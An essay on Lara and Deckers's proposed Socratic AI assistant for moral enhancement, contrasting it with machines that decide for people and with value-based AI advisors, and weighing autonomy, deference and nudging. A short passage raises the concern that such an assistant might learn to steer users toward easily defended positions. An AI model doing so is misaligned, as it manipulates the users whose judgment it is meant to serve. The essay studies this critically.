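# The Socratic Assistant: Lara and Deckers's Alternative to AI Moral Advisors

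## Moral enhancement by machine and the designs Lara and Deckers reject

The Socratic assistant is a design for an AI system that would help people become more moral by questioning their reasoning, as Socrates did with his fellow Athenians, and letting them reach their own conclusions. It comes from Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, and Jan Deckers, an ethicist at Newcastle University. They trace the idea to 2017, when Lara was a visiting researcher at Newcastle and both already had doubts about using biotechnology to improve human beings. Lara and Deckers (2019) published the proposal in the journal *Neuroethics* as *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. They described an assistant with six functions, from checking the facts behind a judgment to advising on how to act on it, and defended it against two rival ways of using AI. In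 *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, Lara (2021) extended the design, named it SocrAI and argued that it could outdo a human teacher using the same method. Both papers rest on the claim that a machine that decides for people, or works out recommendations for them, may improve what they do without making them any better at moral thought, whereas having to defend their own judgments might make them better at it.

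Moral enhancement means making people morally better by deliberate intervention. Authors disagree about whether "better" refers to judgment, motives or behaviour, and this accounts for much of the disagreement over the designs. People have always pursued moral enhancement through religion, literature and schooling. Lara and Deckers think these methods are slow and often ineffective, since lying, corruption, racism and murder persist. They attribute this partly to biology, citing experiments in which identical twins were much more alike in altruism than fraternal twins.

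That diagnosis has led other philosophers to propose moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or other biological means to improve people morally. Candidates include the hormone oxytocin, magnetic stimulation of the brain, and neurofeedback, in which people learn to alter their brain activity by watching a display of it. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu consider such measures urgent and would make them compulsory, because human moral psychology evolved for a society very different from today's. Lara and Deckers list the usual worries about health, autonomy and personal identity, and add that a voluntary scheme would let free-riders exploit people who had taken the treatment. They also find the approach simplistic. For example, a person made more trusting by a drug will trust swindlers too. Morality also requires reading a situation, deliberating and having reasons, and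 AI might help with those without altering the user's biology.

### Leaving the decision to the machine

Lara and Deckers use the term "exhaustive enhancement" for leaving moral decisions entirely to a machine. A designer builds a conception of morality into the system, and everyone, including the designer, then follows its decisions. In the direct form, the machine controls people's behaviour, for example through a brain implant. In the indirect form, people can disobey, but a machine or a political system penalises them for it.

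The most extreme source for the idea is the philosopher Eric Dietrich's *Homo sapiens 2.0*, which starts from how children develop morally. They learn that other people have fears, hopes and pains like their own. Then they take a harder step, which Dietrich calls the Copernican turn, and conclude that because they matter and others are like them, others matter too. Dietrich argues that people have a duty to go further in this direction, because by falling short they harm one another and other animals. But evolution gave people strong preferences for kin, for their own group and for mating. Dietrich holds that education will not remove these preferences, and traces child abuse, racism and other ordinary wrongs to them. Machines would not have this evolutionary past, so Dietrich concludes that if engineers could give them intelligence and sympathy, humanity's duty would be to build them and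 then let itself die out.

This plan would replace people without enhancing them. For machines that would correct human decisions instead, the two papers cite the computer scientist James Gips, and Lara describes the proposal as one of overriding people. But Gips's *Towards the Ethical Robot* doesn't propose that machines overrule anyone. Gips observes that few human beings live as moral saints but a robot could, and that a government or a philanthropist might release thousands of such robots to help people. Gips also suggests that a robot able to reason ethically might serve best as an adviser, explaining which action would be best and why. Exhaustive enhancement is the most extreme design and has hardly any defenders. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, report that most writers on the subject think it a bad idea to let machines do people's moral thinking. The objections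 to it still matter because some of them also apply to more modest designs.

Lara and Deckers begin by asking whose morality the machine would follow. Utilitarians want the most happiness overall, deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and contractualists and virtue ethicists start from other principles. Gips had already found the leading theories hard to program, because nobody knows how to measure well-being so that one person's can be added to another's, and a list of rules such as "Don't kill" and "Keep your promise" needs a way of settling conflicts between them. One could build a machine for each theory and let users pick, but Lara and Deckers think this would make things worse, since people who have handed their judgment to different machines have given up any chance of reaching agreement. They also don't expect much from averaging what people already think.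 Researchers at MIT put dilemmas about driverless cars to more than two million people in over two hundred countries, and the answers varied markedly between cultures. Another worry is that whoever builds the system will build it to suit themselves.

Even if everyone agreed, a programming error or a short circuit could make the machine go wrong, and people would then carry out acts that match nobody's values. A believer in the project could reply that a superior moral agent would notice and correct its own faults. That reply depends on whether a machine could be a moral agent at all.

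### Geoff and the mussels

Lara and Deckers say a computer could not become a moral agent. They reject the comparison with children, who are not moral agents at birth but become so later. They argue that children come to abandon their parents' assumptions without being programmed to, whereas a computer changes its algorithms only if somebody designed it to.

They illustrate the difference with a man called Geoff, who grew up eating mussels every Friday and thinks it fine to eat them. Stranded on an island where he cannot buy mussels, he finds some on the beach and cooks them. A computer could simulate his reasoning: Geoff approves of other people killing mussels for food, and he is a person, so consistency requires him to approve of doing it himself. But the computer reaches this conclusion only because a programmer told it to respect consistency. Philosophers since Kant have called judgments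 such as "consistency is good" synthetic, because they do not follow from the meanings of the words. A person who rejects this one therefore makes no logical mistake. To adopt the principle for itself, the computer would have to grasp why consistency matters.

In a second version, the animals on the beach look like mussels but belong to a species no human has ever seen. Geoff decides to treat them as mussels. He may base this on how they look or behave, but it would be wrong for him to decide beforehand that nothing else counts. The animals might communicate with him, for example. Lara and Deckers imagine them saying "cook me" just before they go into the boiling water, which touches Geoff so much that he changes his mind. Lara and Deckers argue that a computer would still advise him to treat the animals as mussels. They accept that a program might recognise a human face it had not processed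 before and give it the same moral weight as other human faces. But they think computers only mimic synthetic judgments, using parameters "specified ahead of time", a phrase they take from the physicist Roger Penrose.

This example combines two claims. One is that computers respond only to considerations that someone fixed in advance. That was true of the programs Lara and Deckers were considering, such as JEREMY, which applied Bentham's utilitarianism, but it was already doubtful as a claim about all computers. Volkman and Gabriels cite AlphaGo as evidence against the old belief that you only get out of an algorithm what you put in. The program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Go is a limited example, though, because the rules determine who has won, and AlphaGo had only to find new ways of winning.

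Language models are a better test of the claim, and by 2025 and 2026 they had made it outdated. Their designers do not list which features of a situation matter morally. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and the model then responds to whatever description it receives. Given the story of an unknown shellfish that speaks at the edge of the pot, a leading model will treat the speech as a reason to stop and find out what the creature is, although no programmer listed talking shellfish as relevant. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so in a thin sense something is still specified ahead of time, but it is not a fixed list of considerations. Geoff's brain also has some definite wiring when he walks onto the beach. None of this settles how far anyone should trust a model's sensitivity, especially in cases unlike anything people have written about.

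Lara and Deckers also claim that moral judgment requires emotional sensitivity, and that no computer has any. They know of none that shows more concern for human interests than a deckchair does, and they doubt that an "aggregate of molecules" put together by human beings ever could. Tests of ability cannot settle this, because a reader who thinks that judging something cruel involves being moved by it can dismiss even a model's faultless answers as imitation. Lara and Deckers offer little argument for the claim beyond their doubt. Human beings are also aggregates of molecules, so the objection must depend on the computer being "put together by human beings", and they do not explain why that should matter. Dietrich agrees that sympathy is central to morality but expects that machines could have it. *Limitations of Computational Morality*, a more recent discussion, leaves open whether AI systems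 can acquire moral behaviour or agency.

Even if the claim is true, a machine's lack of feeling would not by itself make its moral advice unwise to follow if that advice were reliably good. Doctors do well to rely on a thermometer even though it does not feel the patient's fever.

Lara's later work is hard to reconcile with the Geoff passage's view that computers cannot cope with anything their designers did not foresee. Lara says SocrAI would itself make ethical judgments about users' answers and apply them in the "complex and novel situations" that users bring to it. These judgments concern whether an answer meets standards of rigour, and Lara denies that the system would have consciousness, intentions or free will, so the passage's point about feeling is unaffected.

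### What people would lose by obeying

Lara and Deckers argue that if machines only simulate judgment, obeying one would freeze morality at the date of its design. A machine built in the nineteenth century would have kept that century's opinions about slavery and the role of women, and one built today would preserve mistakes that nobody has yet noticed. Language models have weakened the premise that machines only simulate judgment, since a current model can produce objections to the opinions prevailing in its training text. But Lara and Deckers also argue, following John Stuart Mill, that moral change needs dissent, and nobody dissents if everyone obeys. This argument does not depend on what machines can do. Volkman and Gabriels cite Rosa Parks, who broke Alabama's law in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and again by refusing to pay the fine. A system designed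 for consistency and compliance would have counted both acts as faults.

The last objection is that exhaustive enhancement would end morality itself. If no human being can tell right from wrong, obeying the machine is blind faith, even if its answers are right. Volkman and Gabriels add that nobody could check a moral oracle's answers without already knowing the right ones. If some people can tell right from wrong, they risk losing that ability by leaving moral judgment to a machine. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss through lack of practice "moral deskilling." In 2019 it was a forecast, not a measured effect, though the mechanism is familiar. A better machine would make the problem worse, because more people would rely on it and fewer could catch its errors.

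Under the direct form, people would take no real part in "their" decisions. The indirect form leaves them a choice but gives them strong reason not to exercise it, and Lara and Deckers doubt that such a regime would tolerate much deviance. They also fear that people will credit a machine that is good at mimicry with superior judgment. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that people increasingly attribute morality to AI systems, which makes this fear reasonable.

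This is the strongest of the five objections because it applies even to a machine that judges better than people do. But it assumes, as Lara and Deckers do, that better conduct matters because it reflects a better agent, so a person steered into good behaviour has not improved. Someone who cares only about how much harm people do each other could accept everything in the last two paragraphs and still want the machine.

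### A machine that works from the user's values

Lara and Deckers use the term "auxiliary enhancement" for a milder arrangement, in which a machine recommends actions based on values the user has chosen. It is one kind of artificial moral advisor, a term that covers any AI system built to help people with moral decisions, whether by verdicts, recommendations or questions. Lara and Deckers discuss two versions, both co-authored by Savulescu, the philosopher who argued for compulsory bioenhancement.

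Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed a system tailored to the individual. The user picks values from a broad list and ranks them, and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. The system works without moral agreement, which answers the objection that moral enhancement must fail because nobody agrees on what is right. Savulescu and Maslen also expect it to increase users' autonomy by helping them overcome psychological limits that keep them from acting on their own values.

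Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) present a later, more philosophical version of the AI moral advisor in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. Their opening example is a person who wants to recycle an empty cup but often throws it in the wrong bin, because she does not know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up. People constantly fall short of their own standards in this way because they lack time, information or a clear head. The proposed remedy borrows from Roderick Firth, who in 1952 analysed moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react to them. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

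No human being fits Firth's description of an ideal observer, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, their advisor would use the user's own principles to select which facts are relevant, so "you ought to do this" becomes "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". For a user who cares about animals, it would suggest restaurants that serve no factory-farmed meat. Users who cannot state their principles could choose a ready-made version. For example, people who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that demands in a given case could use an advisor that Catholic experts had helped to program. Every version would have basic "moral filters", such as a ban on advising theft or killing, and users could always refuse the advice.

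Lara and Deckers have two objections to these designs. First, the user remains too passive. Once she has chosen some values, she can only accept or reject the recommendation, and she need not understand how it follows from those values. If the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before she owned it. Second, her values go unexamined. She is free to re-rank them or switch versions, but people seldom like changing their values, and will like it even less once a machine they trust has been drawing conclusions from them. Lara and Deckers note that Savulescu and Maslen concede that their own system might encourage deference, which is holding a belief because a trusted source asserts it, without understanding the reasons for it.

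The complaint about passivity is strong in some cases and weak in others. The woman with the cup lacks facts about recycling, which moral dialogue would not supply. But when values conflict, for example when loyalty to a friend means deceiving a stranger, a bare recommendation teaches her nothing.

Giubilini and Savulescu had offered a partial answer to the problem of unexamined values two years earlier. Their advisor would sometimes give advice the user finds absurd, which could prompt her to reconsider her principles. If a utilitarian advisor told her to give half her income to charity, she might settle on a third, or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and drop it. Philosophers call this adjustment of principles and particular judgments to each other reflective equilibrium, and here the machine prompts it by applying the user's principles more strictly than she does. Whether real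 users would rethink their values or just ignore the advice is an empirical question, and neither pair of authors offers evidence on it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a later paper on personalised language models, adds a difficulty for both versions: people's values keep changing, and people often do not know what their values are, so a ranking made once may soon be out of date.

The filters also create a problem that Volkman and Gabriels describe as a dilemma. An advisor that works only from the user's existing values respects pluralism but can enhance her only so far, because if her values are bad, it will make her bad conduct more consistent. An advisor with substantive moral views built in can do more, but for anyone who does not share those views it starts to resemble the exhaustive machine, which people must either obey or defy. Keeping the filters to a minimum, as Giubilini and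 Savulescu do, reduces the second problem but leaves more of the first.

The auxiliary design still has advantages. People with different convictions can use the same technology and make the final decision themselves. The design can also be built: *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an advisor made from several language models and treats Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal as foundational. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would even ask its user which criteria she wants to apply when she looks for a restaurant, then store her answers so that it can choose for her next time.

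## How the Socratic assistant would question its user

Lara and Deckers want an assistant that starts without any list of values, whether the designer's or the user's. The user describes a moral problem and proposes an answer. The assistant questions this answer in stages, looking for false premises, vague words and faulty inferences, and the user defends her answer or changes it. She also decides on the final answer. Lara and Deckers compare the assistant to a midwife, as Plato's Socrates compared himself, because it helps the user reach her own judgment.

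Lara and Deckers leave out much of the rest of Plato, including the idea in some dialogues that learning means recollecting what the soul knew before birth. On that view, good questions only bring out knowledge that is already there. They also leave out the search for definitions of virtues such as courage, which takes up many of the early dialogues. Their user wants to know what to do about a particular problem, and she ends with a judgment that has passed tests of fact, logic and ethical rigour.

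### Which Socrates

People may not want a machine to question them like this. In the 2021 paper, Lara thinks that depends on which Socrates the machine imitates. In the early dialogues, Socrates professes ignorance and shows other people that they are ignorant too. Lara cites the scholars Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, who observe that these people seldom enjoy it and often become tense and hostile. Socrates can add to their hostility when he relies on a doctrine of his own despite professing ignorance, as Lara thinks he sometimes does, for example in the *Meno*. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates presents himself as a midwife who has a technique but no doctrine to teach. Lara prefers this model because users have less reason to resist if they don't suspect the questioner of leading them to a particular conclusion.

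The midwife's questions are not much gentler, though. Theaetetus offers three definitions of knowledge, and Socrates rejects them all. One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions for their assistant is "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" The midwife model mainly changes what the user believes about the purpose of the questions. Lara admits that many users will still find the questions unpleasant, and that only people who share Socrates' view of the unexamined life will be willing to take part. This seriously limits the assistant as a tool for moral enhancement, because people who never examine their lives may need it most.

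### The six functions

Lara and Deckers took their cue from older teaching software. One program presented the case of Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. The program asked them at intervals whether the doctors should let him die, then showed them material that might change their minds. Lara and Deckers want something more ambitious, a voice assistant that can hold this kind of conversation about any moral problem. They give it six functions:

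- **Empirical support.** Facts cannot prove a moral judgment, but a judgment can rest on a false belief about the facts. The assistant checks for this and asks the user to revise.
- **Conceptual clarity.** The assistant warns the user when a word has several meanings. It draws on dictionaries and records of usage, and also on experts in ethics, because words such as "person" and "guilt" carry moral assumptions.
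- **Argumentative logic.** The assistant points out fallacies and asks for coherence. Someone who defends one action because it makes everyone happier, and another out of respect for persons whatever the consequences, must supply a higher criterion that reconciles the two.
- **Ethical plausibility.** The assistant tells the user what the main ethical theories imply. It also tells her when she departs from common sense or the law, since strict argument can lead to absurd conclusions. It should not take the side of common sense, only make her think harder.
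- **Awareness of personal limitations.** Sensors monitor the user's body and surroundings, and the assistant warns her about things that impair judgment, such as lack of sleep, hunger, drugs, heat or noise.
- **Advice on carrying out a decision.** The model here is the software that combines a patient's symptoms and history with medical databases to suggest a treatment. The assistant would take the user's decision, work out how it might affect other people, and suggest how best to act on it.

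### An invented example

In an invented case, Nadia discovers that her colleague and friend Tom has been claiming private dinners as client meals, worth about €200 a month. She tells the assistant that she has decided not to report him, out of loyalty. The assistant asks why loyalty settles the matter. She replies that Tom did her work for weeks while she was ill, that loyal people do not turn in their friends, and that nobody is harmed anyway.

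Whether anybody loses is a factual matter, so the assistant's empirical function leads it to ask next who pays for the dinners. Its databases don't contain the answer, which is in the firm's accounts, so it can only ask Nadia to check. She finds that the firm bills the dinners to its clients.

For conceptual clarity, the assistant asks Nadia whether by loyalty she means keeping Tom's secret or looking after his interests. Keeping the secret could harm his interests, since he will be in worse trouble if an auditor finds the claims next year. Nadia says she means looking after his interests.

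The logical function then prompts two questions. Nadia has been reasoning as if she must either report Tom or say nothing, so the assistant asks whether she has any other option. She said earlier that a manager was wrong to hide a friend's false timesheets, so the assistant asks how her own case differs. She answers that it was the manager's job to check the timesheets, whereas nobody has asked her to check Tom's expenses. That answer is reasonable, so the assistant should accept it and move on.

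To test ethical plausibility, the assistant tells her that such claims are legally fraud, and that philosophers disagree about how far friendship can justify favouring one person over others. It asks how she would answer someone who thinks she owes more to the clients than to Tom. Finally, her watch shows that she slept four hours last night, and it is now almost midnight. The assistant's personal limitations function prompts it to ask whether she has to decide tonight.

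In the morning Nadia decides to tell Tom that she knows, and that she will report him unless he repays the money within a week. The assistant can now advise her on how to do it. It asks whether her contract obliges her to report fraud at once, and suggests that she speak to Tom in private.

She could also have stuck to her first answer, saying that she accepted the clients' loss, knew that most people would disagree, and would want anyone else's friend to keep quiet too. The assistant would then have had no objections left. Because it leaves the verdict to the user, its last function would have been to help her keep quiet.

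### What SocrAI adds

Lara proposes to build SocrAI by combining standards that the designers code in with learning from experience. The designers would code in rules for reasoning well, but no moral principles such as "maximise happiness". The principles in ethical machines kept conflicting, a familiar problem that Lara expects SocrAI to avoid because the demand for precise concepts will seldom conflict with the demand for valid logic. Learning from experience would make SocrAI better at conversation and at applying its standards to new answers. It might learn, for example, that users become more precise if it lets a vague word pass and follows the argument to the end.

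Lara thinks this kind of learning is safe because SocrAI only seeks better arguments and never tries to bring about the right action. But Neira Castro (2024), in *De la biomejora moral a la IA para la mejora moral*, warns that the system might start giving unintended advice while looking for ways to improve its teaching. Even without giving advice, SocrAI may learn to steer users towards whatever position is easiest to defend if it learns from how often their answers pass its tests.

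The assistant's technical models in 2021 were IBM's Project Debater, which collected arguments from legal and academic databases to debate human opponents, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A developer today would probably write the standards as instructions to a language model. The model's training would then determine what it treats as vague or inconsistent, so the learned part would handle much of what Lara assigned to the coded part.

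Lara adds a seventh function, helping users imagine how other people think and feel. She calls this cognitive empathy and distinguishes it from compassion, because a person can understand someone's pain without sharing it or wanting to relieve it. SocrAI would use virtual reality for this. The user would wear a headset, and an avatar would move as she moved, so that she would seem to be in another person's position. Nadia could be the client who pays for Tom's dinners, or Tom on the day the auditor calls. Lara recommends avatars that represent roles rather than particular personalities, to reduce bias. But if the scene's designer guesses wrongly how the client feels, a vivid scene could mislead Nadia more than her own vague imagination would.

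Lara's other additions are precautions. SocrAI should not look like a human or an animal, because people become attached to companion robots that do, and even attribute mental states to them. It should also not imitate the user's emotions. This reverses the 2019 paper, in which Lara and Deckers welcomed software "personalities" that resembled the user's own and spoke in a way that suited the user's mood, since people would trust them more. By 2021 Lara thought such affinity could make users dependent on the assistant or let a malicious designer manipulate them. The later view fits the midwife model better, since a user who agrees with the assistant because it sounds like her has not been persuaded by an argument.

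A cold machine may put people off. Lara replies that people got used to telephones and online shopping, and that violent, irritable or shy people may find a machine easier to deal with than a human teacher. Users could pause the conversation at any point and ask where a piece of information came from and what authority it has.

### Judging answers by formal standards

SocrAI must constantly judge its user's answers, although the mussels example was meant to show that computers cannot make moral judgments. Lara even classifies SocrAI as an artificial moral agent.

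Lara answers that the standards are formal and concern only the rigour of an argument. This is a fair, if limited, reply, because a machine can apply a standard without valuing it, as a spell-checker does with spelling. Similarly, SocrAI's designers could decide that consistency is good and leave the machine to look for contradictions.

The reply covers the simplest questions in Nadia's case. A machine can notice a flat contradiction or a false statement about who pays for the dinners without having moral views. But to accept her answer about the manager, it has to judge that a duty to check timesheets is a morally relevant difference between the two cases. It also has to choose what to ask. It asked who pays for the dinners, not which restaurant Tom went to, because who bears the loss matters morally.

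Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, complain that Lara and Deckers never specify what patterns of reasoning their assistant should follow. They separate working out what a value requires in a particular situation, such as what loyalty requires of Nadia here, from checking whether an action meets that requirement. Checking is deduction, which is close to what Lara means by formal. Working out the requirement is harder to formalise, because the idea of loyalty does not include a rule about expense claims.

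Galatolo and colleagues tested 18 open language models on both steps and scored the models' written reasoning with a classifier trained on human ratings. The best model overall, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, passed 97% of the time when it checked actions against a requirement but only 70% when it derived the requirement from a value. These scores are out of date, since the models were small or old by today's standards and the study left out models that reason at length before they answer, but the distinction between the two steps does not depend on them.

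*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) supports the same point. Although the AI's role is to explore the reasoning with the user, not to persuade her, the paper calls for argument schemes specific to ethics. These are templates for common kinds of moral argument, each with critical questions that test it. If good questions about ethics require such templates, general rules of logic are not enough to produce them.

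Lara's answer therefore covers only part of what SocrAI has to do. For the rest, SocrAI must recognize which considerations matter morally. Current language models can do this, so it makes more sense to reject the 2019 paper's denial than to abandon the assistant.

### Compared with a human teacher

A trained person could question people in the same way, so Lara compares SocrAI with a teacher who has philosophical training, access to the same databases and the same commitment to neutrality. Lara thinks SocrAI would handle information better, because it can process more of it, faster and without tiring, and can monitor whether the user has slept or eaten. SocrAI does have this advantage with scientific facts and with what philosophers have said about a problem. The advantage is smaller in cases like Nadia's, where the facts are specific to one firm and a teacher who knew the firm might ask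 about the clients sooner.

Lara judged human teachers to be more agile in dialogue than virtual assistants. In 2021 the assistants missed nuances and implied meanings, which made conversation with them slow and sometimes useless. Language models have largely removed this problem, at least in writing. In OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), a student describes a three-hour session on one technical concept with a tutor that "doesn't get tired of my questions". OpenAI chose this testimonial, so it is poor evidence that the teaching was good, but the assistants of 2021 could hardly have kept up such a conversation.

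Lara also worried that SocrAI would at first be too expensive for many people, although prices would probably fall and governments could subsidise it. It would then be more available than any teacher, at any hour and in many languages. The price of the software has fallen faster than this suggests. OpenAI offered study mode to free users from the start, and its current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, lists the mode as available on every plan worldwide, subject to the usual message limits. SocrAI's sensors and virtual reality would still require equipment that many people do not own.

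### Question-asking modes in use

Study mode is one of several products that question users instead of simply answering them. In April 2025 Anthropic announced a learning mode for universities that asks students questions such as "What evidence supports your conclusion?" (*Introducing Claude for Education*, 2025). The company later opened it to all users, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* describes a similar mode that asks probing, open-ended questions.

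These modes differ from SocrAI mainly in subject matter. Companies built them for studying, where a problem usually has a correct answer, and the model holds it back while the student works towards it. The model is closer to the Socrates of the *Meno* than to the midwife of the *Theaetetus*. In the *Meno*, Socrates uses questions to lead a boy to a result in geometry that Socrates already knows. The student also tends to begin with a question or a worksheet, whereas SocrAI's user begins with her own verdict.

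The study modes are also easier to bypass. A user can normally switch study mode off and ask for the answer, although some universities require it and parents can schedule it for teenagers. OpenAI acknowledges that its study mode sometimes gives direct answers anyway. At launch, it ran on written instructions to the model. OpenAI chose this approach because the instructions were quick to revise, and accepted that it would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes.

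But Nadia could still take her problem to one of these modes, or give an ordinary chatbot the six functions as instructions. That would produce a rough SocrAI without the sensors or the headset. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), the philosopher Jon Rueda, then a doctoral student at Granada, said that nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara about it. Since then, much of what it needed has become available in ordinary consumer products.

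Neira Castro, writing in collaboration with a SocrAI research project at Granada, proposes three criteria for assessing the assistant. Reversibility means people can switch it off if it proves harmful. Progressive implementation means developers start with a few functions and add others as each proves safe. Scalability means the assistant can incorporate new technology and reach many users, so that what one person learns can help others.

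Neira Castro chose these criteria partly to show the advantages of AI over genetic engineering, which may be impossible to undo, and SocrAI does well in that comparison. But SocrAI is only partly reversible, because switching it off does not restore the opinions and habits a user had before. Scalability can also reduce safety, since a fault in the questioning would reach every user of the same version. Study mode already meets the three criteria fairly well, because users can turn it off, OpenAI can revise it, and it is available worldwide. However, the criteria don't measure whether an assistant would ask Nadia the right questions.

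## Whether questioning protects autonomy and builds moral skill

Even the right questions would improve Nadia only if answering them changed how she judges. In the 2021 paper, Lara argues that they would, and that rival methods would not. The argument turns on autonomy and has four premises:

1. To enhance people morally, an intervention must increase their autonomy.
2. Autonomy is self-determination, not merely having alternatives to choose from.
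3. Drugs, verdicts, advice and some nudges bypass people's reflection or replace it, so they do not increase autonomy.
4. Having to answer questions exercises reflection, so it does increase autonomy.

Lara concludes that, of these methods, only questioning enhances people morally.

### Autonomy without alternatives

The philosopher John Harris objected to moral bioenhancement because it would take away the "freedom to fall", the possibility of doing wrong. Lara sides with Savulescu and Persson, who answer Harris by imagining a God Machine, an intelligent computer that lets people act as they like unless they are about to cause great harm or injustice. Savulescu and Persson argue that these people would have fewer options than we have now but would still act freely, just as a decent person who would never consider murder is no less free than a villain.

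In her case the God Machine never intervenes, and her own values explain her actions, just as they would without it. For Lara, autonomy therefore depends on what leads a person to act. People act autonomously when they have thought about the values behind an action, identify with those values, and have the confidence and self-control to follow them.

The thought experiment supports this distinction, but the machine also stops people who do intend to kill. An outside will then governs them, so they lose autonomy on Lara's definition. Anyone who still wants the machine must think preventing the murder matters more than their autonomy.

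### Whether better conduct can outweigh the loss

Some defenders of bioenhancement think greater well-being for many could compensate for some lost autonomy. Lara cites David DeGrazia, and Savulescu and Persson, for this view but explicitly declines to assess it, asking instead whether AI could bring the same benefits without the loss of autonomy. That leaves the first premise undefended against the people most likely to reject it, who would still choose a drug if it prevented much more harm than questioning did.

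Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, illustrate the dispute with two women who lose their tempers, hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years working on her character, while Beth takes a pill that instantly gives her the same character Alison ends up with. A critic could say that the pill makes Beth's achievement less valuable, because achievements owe their value to effort and ability. Climbing a mountain, for example, has a value that taking a helicopter to the summit lacks. But Gordon and colleagues point out that someone could accept this and still favour the pill, because other people may die or be mistreated during the years Alison takes to improve.

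Lara could reply by defining moral enhancement as a greater ability to make one's own decisions, as the paper does when it assesses advisors. That would make the premise true by definition, but Beth's defenders can answer that they care about something else. Lara also says that autonomy is crucial to well-being and to being a person. This is a reason to give autonomy considerable weight, but it leaves open whether preventing enough harm could outweigh it. The argument is therefore strongest where the rival methods would improve conduct about equally well.

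The objection that technology makes moral achievement less valuable does not apply to the Socratic assistant. Gordon and colleagues distinguish technologies that would determine a moral change by themselves from those that only help a person change. A user cannot improve through Socratic dialogue without thinking, just as she cannot learn from Tolstoy without reading him. This argument assumes that the dialogue works roughly as its designers hope, and Gordon and colleagues say that whether it does is an open empirical question.

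### Being told and being shown

Lara's case against advice depends on a difference between two ways of learning from someone. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain it with two people, Sonja and Rahij, who are deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij notices that it is raining. If he tells Sonja, she defers to him, and her belief is only as reliable as his testimony. If he points at the window, she sees for herself. Landes and colleagues call this second way learning by inspiration. It can work even when the speaker knows nothing about the matter. If Rahij jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her new paper, the joke might lead her to notice a real mistake. By the same reasoning, a language model could prompt a moral insight without being a moral expert.

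They give several reasons against deferring on moral questions. First, someone who understands why stealing from a friend is wrong can apply that understanding to new cases, while someone who knows only that it is wrong has little to go on. An authority can't pass on this understanding, because the learner has to connect the reasons herself. The second reason comes from the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who thinks people owe it to their communities to use their own moral judgment. In her view, people who defer free-ride on others and leave mistaken priests, parents and philosophers unchallenged. Finally, virtue needs practice. Someone who becomes a vegan only because a philosopher friend says so may behave well without appreciating what was wrong with eating animals.

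Landes and colleagues also ask what happens when users lose access to the machine. A user who gained understanding keeps it, while one who merely deferred returns to her old state. The complaint about passive users can therefore be tested in practice by checking what they retain without the machine.

Advice might pass that test if it comes with reasons. Suppose an advisor tells Nadia to speak to Tom first, because he will be in less trouble if he repays the money before an auditor finds the claims. She can use that reason again without the advisor. Landes and colleagues object mainly to advice without reasons, and they accept that even a blunt moral claim can inspire thought if the user treats it as something to examine. They also note that a question such as "are you *sure* you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as a command. In one of Lara and Deckers's own sample questions,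 the machine asks the user whether she is aware that her assertion has no scientific basis, and she may accept that claim just because the machine made it.

Half of Lara's definition of autonomy is acting on values one already identifies with. Advice can also help people do this, as it would help the woman with the cup. Lara concedes that advisors respect autonomy more than machines that users must obey, but doubts that the gain is significant, because users don't have to follow the reasoning behind the advice.

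There is evidence that people can ignore the reasons they are given. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument. When the advice came from ChatGPT with an argument, 70% of those advised to push thought it right, against 27% of those advised not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, which were not statistically distinguishable from those with one. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma.

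The experiment used ChatGPT's answers from 2022, a single dilemma and a five-minute session. It measured whether people followed the advice, not whether they could use its reasons later. So it shows that adding reasons to advice does not prevent deference, but leaves open whether some people learn from those reasons.

### When a nudge becomes manipulation

A nudge changes how choices are presented so that people are more likely to choose one option, without removing the others or changing incentives much. In 2021 Lara judged nudges by their effect on reflection, which a prompt to wait before deciding encourages. Lara also approved of Michał Klincewicz's proposal for robots that would help people think clearly through Stoic exercises, such as not worrying about what they cannot control. But Lara rejected nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to steer people towards a particular ethical position.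 Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin had imagined companion robots that would foster attitudes in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. Lara thought users might go along with such a robot without reflecting on those principles. AI would make the problem worse, because a system that learns from a user's past behaviour can keep adjusting its influence in ways that are hard to inspect.

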